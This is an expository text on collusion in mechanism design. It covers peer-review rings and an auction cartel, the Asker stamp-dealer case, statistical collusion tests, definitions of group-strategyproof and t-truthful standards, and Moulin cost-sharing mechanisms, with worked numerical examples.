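In the peer-review model, partners who agree to inflate each other's reviews can break the agreement. Suppose a reviewer happens to be assigned a partner's paper. Writing an inflated review takes effort and risks a sanction, and it doesn't change the review that the partner writes separately. If the two will never deal with each other again, each does better by reviewing honestly, however valuable an acceptance is. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper, send a submission number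 or answer a post seeking partners.

Xing and Brian argue that three features of the setting rescue the arrangement. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines two to three months apart, and the recruitment group remembers who failed to deliver. If colluders drop a partner for good after a visible betrayal, cooperation is worthwhile only when the weight they give to the next round, including the chance that the partnership lasts that long, is at least

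(s + e)/b + c/(ρb)

Here b is the value of one inflated review to its recipient, s the expected sanction for writing one, e the effort of making it convincing, c the loss from using up a bid, and ρ the chance that a bid leads to an assignment. If b = 1, s = 0.05, c = 0.02, ρ = 0.5 and e = 0.40, a deal holds only if reviewers value the next round at least 0.49 times as much as the current one. If a language model reduces e to 0.08, the threshold falls to 0.17. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the same reduction in effort raised the share of reviewers able to sustain a deal from 68 to 92 per cent.

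The formula covers only cheating that a partner can see, and bids are secret. A partner who doesn't get the paper may have bid and been unlucky, or may never have bid. Colluders could agree to part after k rounds in a row without an assignment. If k is too small, bad luck will break up partnerships in which both sides are bidding, and if it is too large, a partner can stop bidding for a long time before the partnership ends. In the simulation, colluders who combine several methods of avoiding detection get the assignment 67 per cent of the time, and any k from 3 to 5 works. If the conference adds enough randomness to its assignments to lower this to 31 per cent, k would have to be at least 6.19 to avoid too many accidental break-ups and at most 5.42 to deter cheating, so no value of k works. The exact figures depend on quantities that no conference publishes, such as the value of an inflated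 review. But the simulation shows that random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to check on each other.

### A ring of stamp dealers

Few colluders leave records of how they divided the money. One exception is a ring of 11 wholesale stamp dealers that operated mainly in New York for 15 to 20 years, until an outside dealer reported it to antitrust authorities in 1997. For *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, Asker (2010) obtained the ring's records from the New York Attorney General's office. They cover a year of knockouts and include the members' bids, the side payments and the final prices. His main data set covers 11 sales with 1,781 lots, of which the ring won 58 per cent.

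Before each sale, members sent sealed bids to a taxi driver employed by the ring. He was paid $30 an hour, plus $50 from each member active in the sale. He told members who had won each knockout and usually bid for the ring at the public English auction, stopping at the winner's knockout bid. If the ring got the lot, the winner compensated every other member whose knockout bid was above the final price.

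At a Sotheby's sale in June 1997, four members of the ring bid $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100 for a lot that the ring then won for $6,750. The lowest bidder got nothing, because $5,100 was below the price. The winner kept half of the $750 between the price and the third bid, and the second and third bidders split the other half, getting $187.50 each. The winner also kept half of the $500 between the second and third bids, and the second bidder got the other $250. The winner therefore paid out $625. Until the late 1980s, the ring had split each difference equally among the members whose bids covered it, as in the Shapley example.

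Both versions reward exaggeration. The second bidder would have received another 50 cents for every extra dollar they bid, up to the winning bid. Asker proves that members should bid more than a lot is worth to them, unless they have the highest possible value. A member who overbids risks winning the knockout, in which case the driver may buy the lot at a price above its value to that member.

Some members seem to have joined for the payments. One testified that he aimed to "make money from these people as opposed to actually buying the stamps". He took part in 715 knockouts, submitted the highest bid in only 14 per cent of them, and received $22,251 more than he paid out. Asker, drawing on theoretical work by Mailath and Zemsky, explains that a ring with unequal members must either exclude the weak ones or use a more complicated rule that may misallocate the items. The stamp dealers evidently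 preferred to include weak members.

The exaggerated knockout bids also make the damage harder to estimate. A simple method takes the second-highest knockout bid as the competitive price and subtracts what the ring paid, which puts the sellers' losses at $514,900 for the year. To correct for the exaggeration, Asker built a model to infer what the stamps were worth to the members. The model reduces the estimated losses on lots that the ring won by about half. In some auctions the ring helped the seller by pushing the price above the competitive level.

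Because the ring's members exaggerated their values, outside bidders lost lots that they would have won in a fair contest, or won them at inflated prices. Asker estimates that their losses were of the same order of magnitude as the sellers'. Little total value was lost from stamps going to bidders who valued them less, and the ring still profited overall. These estimates assume that each dealer's value was private and independent of the others', and they use only the lots for which exactly two members entered the knockout. Asker also had no record of how many outsiders bid. The harm to outsiders depends on this ring's payment rule. In the Graham and Marshall knockout, members have no reason to exaggerate, so the ring never outbids an outsider who values the item more.

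The ring held together well. In its early years it expelled one member for not paying his debts and another for being interested only in side payments. After that, the records contain no case of a member losing a knockout and then bidding at the public auction. Robinson's argument predicts this for an English auction, and having the driver do the bidding made cheating even harder.

### Coalitions in a large population

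Public projects can involve thousands of people who never meet, so a coalition may be tiny compared with the population. Green and Laffont hoped that this would limit the damage from collusion. They assume that the values of N people are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A coalition of n members expects the sum of everyone else's reports to be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance N. Its members share this belief and can hold each other to an agreed plan.

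By the rule from the previous section, each member then reports about n times the coalition's average value. As the population N grows, a small group's exaggeration becomes less likely to change the decision. Green and Laffont conclude that, if n doesn't grow too fast, the probability that any coalition of size n can gain each of its members more than some fixed amount, however small, goes to zero. They say in their introduction that n must stay below the square root of N and in their conclusion that it must stay below the sixth root, but their proof supports only the sixth root. For a population of a million, those limits are 1,000 and 10 people. They argue more informally that larger coalitions would struggle to enforce their agreements, would attract attention by exaggerating so much, and would be easy to infiltrate.

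This result has a serious problem, because Green and Laffont look for the best lie by finding where a slightly larger exaggeration stops helping. This finds a lie close to the truth, but an enormous lie can do much better. Suppose that two supporters each value a project at 1 and that the total of 10,000 other people's reports has mean 0 and standard deviation 100. If each supporter reports 2, following the rule, each gains about 0.002 on average compared with telling the truth. If each reports 50, the tax costs them about 3.5 each on average. But if each reports 1,000, the project is almost certain to go ahead, and neither pays any tax unless the others' total is below −1,000, which is ten standard deviations from the mean. Since the project would otherwise have failed about half the time, each supporter gains about 0.5.

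The size of the population therefore offers little protection if people can report any number they like. The supporters' main worry is that someone on the other side also reports an extreme number. If the others' reports totaled −1,500, the project would still go ahead, but each supporter would owe a tax of 500.

A limit on reports prevents enormous lies. If no report can exceed B in either direction, n supporters can add at most nB to the total. With N people, the chance that this changes the decision is at most about 0.4 × nB/√N. With a limit of 10, two supporters among 10,000 people could change the decision at most 8 per cent of the time, and each would gain less than 0.1. The gain per supporter now vanishes as N grows, if n grows more slowly than √N. But anyone whose true value lies beyond the limit can no longer report it.

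### Signs in the data

A designer who runs the same kind of auction many times can look for collusion in the bids. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) proposes two tests for auctions in which firms compete for contracts. Both begin by estimating how a firm's bid depends on observable factors that affect its cost, such as its distance from the site and how much other work it has, and on the same factors for its rivals.

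The first test is for conditional independence. Once the estimates account for the known influences on bids, the unexplained parts of competing firms' bids should be unrelated. If two firms have agreed that one will lose, the loser may set its bid by adding something to the winner's, and the unexplained parts will then move together. The second test is for exchangeability, which means that a firm responds to a change in a rival's costs in the same way whichever rival it is. A ring member fails this test if it bids lower when an outsider's costs fall but ignores the costs of a fellow member that has promised not to compete.

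Honest firms can also fail a test for collusion. If every bidder knows that a site has difficult ground but the records don't mention it, their bids will all be unexpectedly high. Asker faced the same problem in studying stamp auctions, because dealers who examined a lot could see things that the catalogue left out. He had to allow for this in his model, and doing so changed his estimates significantly.

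Colluders can also pass tests for collusion. If all the firms in a market add 10 per cent to their competitive bids, the unexplained parts of their bids remain independent and each firm still treats its rivals alike. Graham and Marshall describe a subtler way to hide a ring in English auctions. A second ring member stays in the bidding for a while, and the ring chooses this member's drop-out price so that it follows the same pattern as an honest loser's. The auctioneer then learns nothing from the final price. A simple search for low prices would also have missed the auctions in which the stamp ring drove prices up.

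In Xing and Brian's simulation of a conference with 6,000 submissions, the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed when 5 per cent of the reviewers colluded. Colluders who combined several methods of avoiding detection displaced 70 honest papers, but the papers that replaced them were nearly as good, so an audit of overall quality would not reveal the collusion. The four detectors they tested also did poorly. The best F₁ score was 0.322, where a score of 1 means that a detector catches every colluder and accuses nobody else.

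Anyone who acts on such a test must also decide which mistakes to tolerate. Kudva and colleagues design an auction that sets its price using only bids from people a detector has labelled honest, and offers suspected colluders only leftover items. They find that wrongly labelling an honest bidder as a colluder does more harm in this auction than missing a colluder, so a seller who uses it should be cautious about labelling bidders as colluders.

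## How to choose a standard of protection against coalitions

Since collusion is hard to detect, a designer may prefer a mechanism under which colluders gain nothing. How much protection to demand depends on whether colluders can pay one another. If they cannot, the mechanism only has to prevent lies that every member is willing to tell. If they can, it must also prevent lies that hurt one member a little and benefit another a lot. This stronger protection rules out almost every mechanism in which one person's report affects another person's terms.

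### The standards in symbols

Let C be any coalition, with any true types for its members and any reports from the outsiders. Let h be the full list of reports when all the members are honest, and let m be the list when they make some joint misreport. Member *i*'s payoff, value minus payment, is uᵢ(h) in the first case and uᵢ(m) in the second.

A mechanism is *weakly group-strategyproof* if every joint misreport leaves somebody in the coalition no better off:

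uᵢ(m) ≤ uᵢ(h) for at least one member *i*

It is *strongly group-strategyproof* if no joint misreport helps one member without hurting another:

if uⱼ(m) > uⱼ(h) for some member *j*, then uᵢ(m) < uᵢ(h) for some member *i*

It is *t-truthful* if no coalition of up to t agents can raise its total payoff:

Σ uᵢ(m) ≤ Σ uᵢ(h), summed over the members of C, whenever C has at most t members

Goldberg and Hartline proposed t-truthfulness in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (2004) because the group-strategyproof standards assume that coalition members who gain will never compensate those who lose. Under a t-truthful mechanism, a coalition of at most t agents cannot increase its members' total utility by misreporting, so they have no joint gain to share.

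The definitions are in order of strength. The strong standard implies the weak one, because a joint misreport that makes every member strictly better off also helps one member without hurting any other. For coalitions of up to t agents, t-truthfulness implies the strong standard, because a joint misreport that helps one member without hurting any other raises the total. T-truthfulness does not cover larger coalitions. For a coalition of one, all three definitions reduce to individual truthfulness.

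### Cases that separate them

The second-price auction for a single item meets the weak standard. At most one member of a coalition can win the item, and the others pay nothing and have payoffs of zero. An honest bidder's payoff is never below zero, so any joint misreport by two or more bidders leaves at least one of them no better off than if they had all bid honestly.

The same auction fails the strong standard. With values of 100, 80 and 30, the second bidder can raise the first bidder's payoff from 20 to 70 by bidding 0, and loses nothing by doing so. The auction meets the weak standard only because the second bidder also gains nothing.

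VCG mechanisms for several items may fail even the weak standard. In the earlier auction of two different items, the two small bidders each went from 0 to 1 by exaggerating together.

A mechanism can meet the strong standard and still be vulnerable to collusion. Goldberg and Hartline describe a rule for sharing a fixed cost of 100 among the users of a digital good. The rule finds the largest number k of agents who are each willing to pay 100/k, and serves them at that price. Suppose that one agent values the good at 0.99, another at 100, and 98 others at 1 each. If everyone is honest, only the agent with a value of 100 gets the good, pays 100 and has a payoff of zero. If the agent with a value of 0.99 reports 1 instead, all 100 agents get the good for 1 each. The liar loses 0.01 and the agent with the highest value gains 99. The strong standard allows this because the liar loses, but a side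 payment of 1 from the agent with the highest value to the liar would leave both better off.

| Mechanism | Liars' payoffs under honesty | Payoffs after the lie | Standards that the lie breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-item VCG | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | All three |
| Second-price auction | 20, 0 | 70, 0 | Strong and 2-truthful |
| Cost sharing | 0, 0 | −0.01, 99 | 2-truthful only |

(In the last two rows, only one member of the pair actually lies.)

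The weak standard can be harder to meet than the single-item case suggests. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) notes that the VCG mechanism meets the standard when each bidder wants only one item, but that the standard rules out full efficiency in some auctions where bidders want several identical items. In the earlier sale of three identical items, for example, Ana values successive items at 10 and 6, Ben at 9 and 5, and an outsider at 7, 3 and 1. If Ana and Ben each withhold their bid for a second item, each still wins one, but Ana's price falls from 5 to 3 and Ben's from 6 to 3. Both gain without any side payment.

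In other settings, the weak standard requires nothing beyond individual truthfulness. *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism* (2026) studies a matching procedure in which agents offer contracts to institutions, which choose among them. When the institutions' choices satisfy a condition that limits how contracts can complement each other, the procedure is weakly group-strategyproof whenever it is individually truthful.

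Both group-strategyproof standards can also fail to protect against a coalition that randomizes its bids. In the second-price auction with values of 100, 80 and 30, suppose the first two bidders toss a coin to decide which of them bids honestly while the other bids 0. The price is 30 either way. The first bidder's expected profit rises from 20 to 35, and the second's rises from 0 to 25. Goldberg and Hartline give a similar example in which two bidders draw their bids at random. Bidders who meet often can get the same result by taking turns.

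Randomization by the designer can also make an auction vulnerable to collusion. Goldberg and Hartline describe an auction that offers one bidder an item at 10 and offers a second bidder an item at 10 if the first bidder bids at least 10, and at 1 otherwise. It is strongly group-strategyproof, because the first bidder can lower the second's price only by giving up a profitable purchase. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which bidder gets the fixed offer, and that both value an item at 11. If both bid honestly, each gains 1. If both bid 2, one gets nothing and the other buys at 1, so each expects to gain 5.

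A very small penalty can be enough to formally meet the strong standard. Another of Goldberg and Hartline's auctions nearly always runs the second-price rule, but occasionally picks a bidder at random and offers that bidder a random price. A bidder who helps a partner by bidding 0 then risks missing an offer below their value. If the auction makes the random offer one time in a thousand, the second bidder in the three-bidder example has an expected loss of less than 0.03 from bidding 0, and the first bidder still gains almost 50. Goldberg and Hartline doubt that this auction is much safer than the ordinary second-price auction.

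### Names in the literature

Authors use the same names for different standards. *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism* notes that group strategy-proofness has two standard definitions and adopts the weaker one. Goldberg and Hartline use the unqualified term for the stronger one. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) avoids the ambiguity by calling one "strongly" and the other "weakly" group strategyproof.

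Definitions that allow side payments vary even more. *Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) calls a mechanism bribe-proof if no agent can gain by lying or by paying one other agent to lie. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, 2018) adds a stronger version in which both agents may lie. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions that spread as bidders invite people they know. Its definition of collusion-proofness adds up the coalition's payoffs, but assumes that the members are connected in the network and value the item equally. None of these three definitions covers auctions for space on a blockchain in which the miner who runs the auction joins the coalition. *Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) discusses a standard for this case.

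| Source | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Laffont | Strongly coalition incentive compatible | t-truthful for every t |
| Schummer | Coalitional strategy-proofness | Weakly group-strategyproof |
| Schummer | Bribe-proof | Like 2-truthful, but only one of the pair may lie |
| Goldberg and Hartline | Group strategyproof | Strongly group-strategyproof |
| Mihalák and colleagues | Strongly bribeproof | 2-truthful |
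| Zhang and colleagues | Collusion-proof | No gain in total payoff for connected members with equal values |
| *Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices* | c-SCP | No gain for c users who collude with the miner |

A bribe-proof mechanism can still be vulnerable to two agents lying together. In an example of Schummer's, two agents each get 0 when both are honest. If only one lies, the liar loses 10 and the other gains 2, so no bribe is worth paying. If both lie, each gains 1. A designer who relies on a published guarantee should therefore check who may lie, who may pay, and whether the definition is based on each coalition member's payoff or on the coalition's total.

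### Why efficient rules cannot resist coalitions

Green and Laffont's basic negative result means that no efficient mechanism for a public project can be t-truthful for every t. They also proved that no efficient mechanism can resist manipulation both by single agents and by groups of any one fixed size above one. A designer mainly worried about groups of five therefore can't find an efficient mechanism that resists single agents and groups of five, even by accepting that pairs could manipulate it.

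A short calculation shows the conflict for pairs. Suppose all the outsiders report 0. An efficient, individually truthful mechanism must be a Groves mechanism, so each member of the pair receives an amount equal to the partner's report if the project goes ahead. Each also receives some amount g, whatever the decision, that depends only on the partner's report. Either amount may be negative.

For honesty to be the pair's best policy, their combined receipts cannot change while the decision stays the same, because they would then choose whichever reports brought in more. The receipts must also be the same under both decisions. Otherwise, a pair whose values added up to almost zero would lie to get the better-paid decision. So the combined receipts must always equal some constant K. If the members report a and b, this means

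g₁(b) + g₂(a) = K − (a + b) if a + b ≥ 0, and K if a + b < 0

Now let each report be either 1 or −2. The project goes ahead only if both report 1, which gives four equations:

- g₁(1) + g₂(1) = K − 2
- g₁(−2) + g₂(−2) = K
- g₁(1) + g₂(−2) = K
- g₁(−2) + g₂(1) = K

The top two equations add up to 2K − 2 and the bottom two to 2K, but the left sides contain the same four terms, so no payment rule can satisfy all four equations. Green and Laffont prove the result for larger coalitions by deriving the same kind of contradiction from many more cases.

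### Why resisting pairs requires posted prices

Giving up efficiency helps only to a limited extent. Goldberg and Hartline study mechanisms in which each agent's only private information is the value they place on winning, losers pay nothing, and winners never pay more than they bid. Goldberg and Hartline prove that such a mechanism is 2-truthful exactly when it posts prices, meaning that an agent's chance of winning with a given report does not depend on what anyone else reports. The result also covers random mechanisms when 2-truthfulness is defined by expected payoffs.

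Posted prices are safe against coalitions because one member's report does not affect the others' payoffs. The coalition therefore maximises its total payoff when each member maximises their own, which they do by reporting honestly. It is harder to prove that no other mechanism is safe.

1. **Find the payment that makes honesty best.** Hold everyone else's report fixed, and let x(b) be an agent's chance of winning with a report of b. Individual truthfulness requires that x never fall as b rises. It also fixes the expected payment at b × x(b) minus the area under the curve x from 0 to b. An honest agent with value v then has an expected payoff equal to the area under x from 0 to v.

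2. **Work out what a lie costs.** If the agent reports b instead of v, with b above v, the loss is (b − v) × x(b) minus the area under x from v to b. Suppose that the chance of winning equals the report, so x(b) = b. The loss is then (b − v)²/2. An agent with a value of 0.5 who reports 0.6 sees their expected payoff fall from 0.125 to 0.12, a loss of 0.005. Reporting 0.51 costs only 0.00005, so a lie one tenth the size costs one hundredth as much.

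3. **Compare the partner's gain.** Suppose the partner's payoff rises by 0.02 for every unit by which the agent raises their report. A report of 0.6 earns the partner 0.002, which does not cover the loss of 0.005. But a report of 0.52 earns the partner 0.0004 and costs the agent 0.0002. However slightly the partner's terms depend on the report, a small enough lie pays, because the gain shrinks in proportion to the lie and the cost shrinks with its square.

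4. **Split a large lie into small ones.** The chance of winning may jump instead of rising smoothly, so the general proof divides the distance from v to b into k equal pieces. For each piece, imagine that the agent's true value lies at the bottom and that they report the top. If the mechanism is 2-truthful, the partner cannot gain more from this than the agent loses, and the loss is at most the width of the piece times the rise in x across it. The partner's payoff depends on the agent's report but not on the agent's true value, so the gains from the pieces add up to the gain from the whole move. That total is at most (b − v) × (x(b) − x(v))/k. Since k can be as large as one likes, the partner cannot gain at all.

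5. **Reverse the move.** The same argument shows that the partner cannot gain when the agent's report falls from b to v. Raising the report therefore cannot hurt the partner either, and the partner's payoff does not depend on it.

6. **Recover the posted price.** The partner's honest payoff is the area under the partner's own curve from 0 to their value. The agent's report leaves this area unchanged whatever the partner's value is, so it must leave the whole curve unchanged. This holds for every pair, so no agent's chance of winning depends on anyone else's report.

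The fourth step also explains why simple auctions with sharp cut-offs are open to bribes. An agent whose value is just below the winning price loses almost nothing by bidding just above it. If that bid changes what somebody else gets or pays, a small bribe is enough to induce it.

In this setting, a mechanism that resists collusion by pairs must post prices, and posted prices resist coalitions of every size. A designer who worries only about pairs therefore has the same choice of mechanisms as one who worries about all coalitions. A lottery among people who accept a fixed price does not count as a posted price here, because each person's chance of getting the item depends on how many others accept.

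Posted prices can perform badly when the designer knows little about the agents' values. Suppose a seller has unlimited copies of a digital good and knows only that the values lie between 1 and 1,000. Goldberg and Hartline show that no posted-price mechanism can guarantee more than about a seventh of the profit the seller could earn by seeing the values first and then choosing the best single price.

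Total value can suffer even more when supply is limited. Suppose a mechanism for one item always achieved at least a tenth of the highest possible value. If one of 11 bidders has a value of 1 and the rest have 0, that bidder must win with a probability of at least 1/10, whichever bidder it is. Under posted prices, each bidder's chance stays the same when all 11 have a value of 1, so the mechanism would have to hand out at least 1.1 items on average. The same argument rules out any other fixed fraction when there are enough bidders.

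Schummer had already obtained a similar result for decisions of almost any kind. If nobody can gain by bribing one other agent, then no agent's payoff can depend on another's report. The result requires either finitely many outcomes, with types that can change gradually into one another, or infinitely many outcomes, with a smoothness condition on values. In his example, an office has a noisy air conditioner that lowers the payoff of the neighbouring office by exactly 1, and the occupant may run it by paying the neighbour 1. The occupant's report affects whether the neighbour hears the noise, but the neighbour's payoff stays the same because the payment exactly offsets the noise.

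If the possible types are also varied enough that any agent might care more about any particular outcome, Schummer shows that a bribe-proof mechanism must ignore the reports. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami 2003) reaches the same conclusion under weaker conditions. Buyers who care only about their own purchases do not have such varied types, so the outcome under posted prices can still depend on what each buyer wants.

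### Ways around the impossibility results

When the designer knows the coalitions and no agent belongs to two of them, Green and Laffont's exception applies, and the designer can treat each coalition as a single agent under the VCG rule. In the two-item auction, the small bidders become one bidder who values the pair of items at 2. They would have to pay 10 to beat the large bidder's offer of 10, so they no longer gain by lying.

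A designer who knows the coalitions can get honest reports, but not necessarily more revenue. In the auction with values of 100, 80 and 30, the seller would treat the first two bidders as one bidder with a value of 100, who wins and pays 30, the same price the two could have obtained by lying. The rule also sets only the group's total payment. If the designer groups people who are not colluding, they still need a way to divide the items and the payment, and each may lie to get a better share.

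A designer who does not know the coalitions may be able to ask agents to report them. Green and Laffont's impossibility result concerns mechanisms in which agents report only their values. Chen and Micali get around it with a mechanism in which agents also report which coalition they belong to, and every coalition does best by reporting both truthfully. According to *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies* (Deckelbaum and Micali, 2017), that approach requires an upper limit on values and the power to impose large fines. Deckelbaum and Micali's own mechanism for selling several identical items requires neither, but they also prove that no such mechanism can guarantee efficiency when bidders may have any values for combinations of different items.

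Restricting the possible types can also help, because the proof for posted prices relies on arbitrarily small lies. Mihalák and colleagues consider suppliers whose cost per unit of work is either low or high, say 2 or 6. The buyer picks the cheapest set of suppliers and pays 4 per unit, plus a fixed fee if suppliers need it to take part. A low-cost supplier makes 2 on a unit and a high-cost one loses 2. When a lie changes which suppliers get work, it costs the liar 2 and benefits a partner by at most 2, so no pair can profit. Mihalák and colleagues show that when the buyer needs a route through a network, this protection fails against three colluders or with three possible cost levels.

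Schummer gives another exception, in which people choose a point on a line and each loses 1 for every unit of distance from their favourite point. Suppose five residents want a bus stop at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and the town picks the middle report. If the stop moved from 5 to 10, the middle resident would lose 5 and each resident at 10 would gain 5. One resident at 10 therefore can't profit from bribing the middle resident to report 10, but the two together can. This makes the rule 2-truthful but not 3-truthful. If some residents care more about distance than others, even a single resident may gain enough from the move to bribe the middle one.

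Colluders may also not know each other's types. Schummer's condition assumes that the briber knows what the other agent would otherwise report. A briber who doesn't know this may pay for a report the other agent would have made anyway. Crémer found that, for this reason, pairs cannot manipulate some Groves mechanisms, although three agents can manipulate every Groves mechanism. But *Bribing and Signaling in Second Price Auctions* finds that even simple bribes can produce collusion against the seller when bidders don't know each other's types.

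### Matching the standard to the facts

The table gives the standard to require in each situation and its main cost.

| What the designer knows | Standard to require | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly who colludes with whom | Individual truthfulness, with each coalition as one agent | A ring of bidders still pays a low price |
| Members cannot share gains, and each must gain to take part | Weakly group-strategyproof | No full efficiency in some auctions of several identical items |
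| Members cannot share gains, but will lie for each other at no cost | Strongly group-strategyproof | No second-price auction |
| Members can share gains, and the designer does not know the coalitions | t-truthful | Posted prices, if each agent has one private value |
| Members can also pass items to one another | t-truthful, with the same price for everyone | No special prices for particular buyers |

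The last row follows from an observation by Goldberg and Hartline. If one agent can buy at 50 and another at 80, the first can buy for the second, and the two can split the saving of 30.

The strong standard has another drawback when no money changes hands. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* cites a proof by Bogomolnaia and Moulin for settings where each agent wants one item and finds each item either acceptable or not. They proved that no deterministic mechanism can both meet the strong standard and always choose an outcome where no agent could do better without making another worse off.

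A designer deciding whether coalition members can share gains should count any way one member can compensate another for a loss, including ways that don't involve money. Reviewers can inflate each other's scores, for example, and bidders can take turns winning. When one person owns several accounts, no compensation is needed, because the owner cares only about their combined gain.

A designer who is unsure which standard to choose can compare the members' gains and losses in the most profitable joint misreport. If one member loses 0.01 and another gains 99, the designer should assume that they will find a way to share the net gain, and should require t-truthfulness. The strong standard is more convincing when the member who has to lie would lose a lot and the others could not easily repay the loss.

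The number t should be the size of the largest coalition that could plausibly form and hold together. If each agent has one private value, t = 2 is enough, because the resulting posted prices also resist every larger coalition. For a rule like the one for the bus stop, the designer has to check each size separately.

If posted prices would give up too much value or revenue, the designer can accept a small chance that collusion is profitable. Goldberg and Hartline call a mechanism "t-truthful with high probability" if, for any coalition of up to t agents, the mechanism's random choices usually make it impossible for the coalition to gain by lying.

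## Mechanisms for agents who cannot pay one another

A designer who is confident that colluders cannot pay one another can use rules other than posted prices. These rules may let one person's report affect another's terms, provided they meet one of two standards. Under the strong standard, any joint misreport that helps one member of the colluding group hurts another. Under the weak standard, every joint misreport leaves at least one member no better off. Such rules exist for sharing costs, choosing a point on a scale, trading items and assigning students to schools.

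### Sharing a cost through repeated offers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are considering setting up a workshop that costs 12 however many of them use it. Access is worth 7 to Ana, 5 to Ben and 3 to Carla, and anyone who doesn't pay can be locked out. *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) analyses a procedure for such problems, now known as a Moulin mechanism.

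1. Everyone reports what access is worth to them.
2. The designer divides the cost among them and offers each person access at that share.
3. Anyone whose report is below their share drops out.
4. The designer divides the cost again among those who remain, and repeats the offers until everyone left accepts or nobody is left.

With equal shares, the first offer is 4 each, and Carla refuses. Ana and Ben then face offers of 6, and Ben refuses. Ana alone faces an offer of 12 and refuses too. The workshop never opens, although the three value it at 15 in total.

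The procedure's resistance to coalitions depends on how it sets the shares. Let ξᵢ(S) be person *i*'s share when the users are the group S. The shares are *cross-monotonic* if no one's share rises when others join:

ξᵢ(T) ≤ ξᵢ(S) whenever T includes everyone in S, and *i* belongs to S

Equal shares of a fixed cost meet this condition. Ana's share of the workshop, for example, falls from 12 to 6 to 4 as others join. Unequal shares can meet it too. Suppose a cable to a nearby house costs 6, and extending it to a farther house costs another 4. If the users of each stretch split its cost equally, the near house pays 3 and the far house pays 7. If only one house were connected, the near house would pay 6 and the far house would pay 10.

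Moulin and Shenker assume that costs are submodular, meaning that adding a given person never costs more when the existing group is larger. Cross-monotonic shares then always exist. One way to get them is to charge each person their Shapley value, calculated here from the cost each arrival adds. The shares for the workshop and the cable are both Shapley values.

Equal shares can fail when extra users cause congestion. Suppose a link costs 2 for one user and 6 for two, so the equal share rises from 2 to 3. If both users value access at 2.5, both refuse the offer of 3 and get nothing. But if one reports 3, only the other drops out and the liar gets access for 2, so the procedure is not even individually truthful. Moulin and Shenker report that when costs rise in this way, essentially the only workable rules rank the users in a fixed order and charge each one the cost they add, so two identical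 users may pay different amounts.

### Why coalitions fail without side payments

The procedure is strongly group-strategyproof when the shares are cross-monotonic. To see why, suppose that a coalition lies and none of its members ends up worse off.

1. Everyone who gets access after the lie values it at no less than their share. Outsiders accepted honestly. A coalition member who paid more than their value would have a negative payoff, which is worse than anyone gets by being honest.
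2. These people would also all have stayed in if everyone had been honest. As long as none of them has left, each one's offer is no higher than the share they pay after the lie, because the group still in the procedure is at least as large. So none of them would be the first to leave.
3. The honest outcome therefore includes all of these people and perhaps others. By cross-monotonicity, each of them would have paid no more by being honest, so nobody has gained from the lie.

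Carla could get the workshop opened by reporting 4. All three would then accept at 4, and their payoffs would be 3, 1 and −1. Carla has no reason to do this unless someone compensates her. The protection therefore fails if side payments are possible, because the three gain 3 in total and Ana can pay Carla 2, leaving each of them 1 ahead.

This failure does less harm than a bidding ring. A coalition never benefits from driving anyone out, since each departure leaves the others' shares the same or higher. It does best by keeping in members who would otherwise have refused, and this never raises an outsider's share. Because the payments exactly cover the cost, total value minus cost rises by at least as much as the coalition gains. The main harm is to a designer who wants to use the reports for another purpose, such as deciding how large a workshop to build. Carla's report no longer shows what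 access is worth to her, so the designer can't rely on it for that decision.

Moulin and Shenker also give a converse, which Moulin proved in earlier work. Any strongly group-strategyproof mechanism must give every user the same payoff as a Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares if it covers the cost exactly, never pays users, never charges anyone more than they report, and gives access to anyone who reports a high enough value. A designer who accepts these conditions can therefore focus on choosing the shares.

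### The trade-off between covering costs and efficiency

The workshop example loses 3 in net value because the procedure must cover the cost. According to the published version of Moulin and Shenker's *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (2001), no individually truthful mechanism that covers the cost exactly can also be efficient.

The VCG mechanism instead opens the workshop and charges each user for the loss they cause the others, counting the cost of 12 as part of that loss. Without Ana, the workshop would not open and the others would have a net value of 0. With her, their net value is 5 + 3 − 12 = −4, so she pays 4. By the same calculation, Ben pays 2 and Carla pays 0. The charges raise only 6, so a sponsor must supply the other 6.

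A coalition can also easily exploit this mechanism. If Ana reports 12 instead of 7, she still pays 4, but Ben's charge falls from 2 to 0. If Ben also reports 12, Ana's charge falls to 0, and the sponsor pays for the whole workshop. Moulin and Shenker show that a user who already gets access can always overstate their value without losing anything or hurting another user. They also prove that, in terms of users' payoffs, this is the only efficient and individually truthful mechanism that never pays users and never charges them more than they report. A designer who requires efficiency under these conditions therefore can't remove the weakness.

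How much value can the Moulin mechanism lose? With three users and equal shares of 12, the worst case is when the values are just below 12, 6 and 4. Each person in turn narrowly refuses, and the group forgoes a total value of almost 22 to avoid a cost of 12. The loss is nearly 10. With n users, it can approach

cost × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

Moulin and Shenker prove that Shapley shares have the smallest worst-case loss of any cross-monotonic shares. A rule that ranks the users and charges the whole cost to the first who accepts does much worse. If the cost is 12 and three users each value the service at just below 12, everyone refuses and the loss is nearly 24.

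| Users | VCG: largest deficit | Equal shares: largest loss of value | Ranked users: largest loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 36 |
| 10 | 12 | 23 | 108 |
| 100 | 12 | 50 | 1,188 |

Unlike lost value, which benefits nobody, the sponsor's deficit pays for something that people value. Moulin and Shenker still prefer the mechanisms that cover their costs, because those mechanisms resist coalitions and let the designer choose among many ways of sharing the cost.

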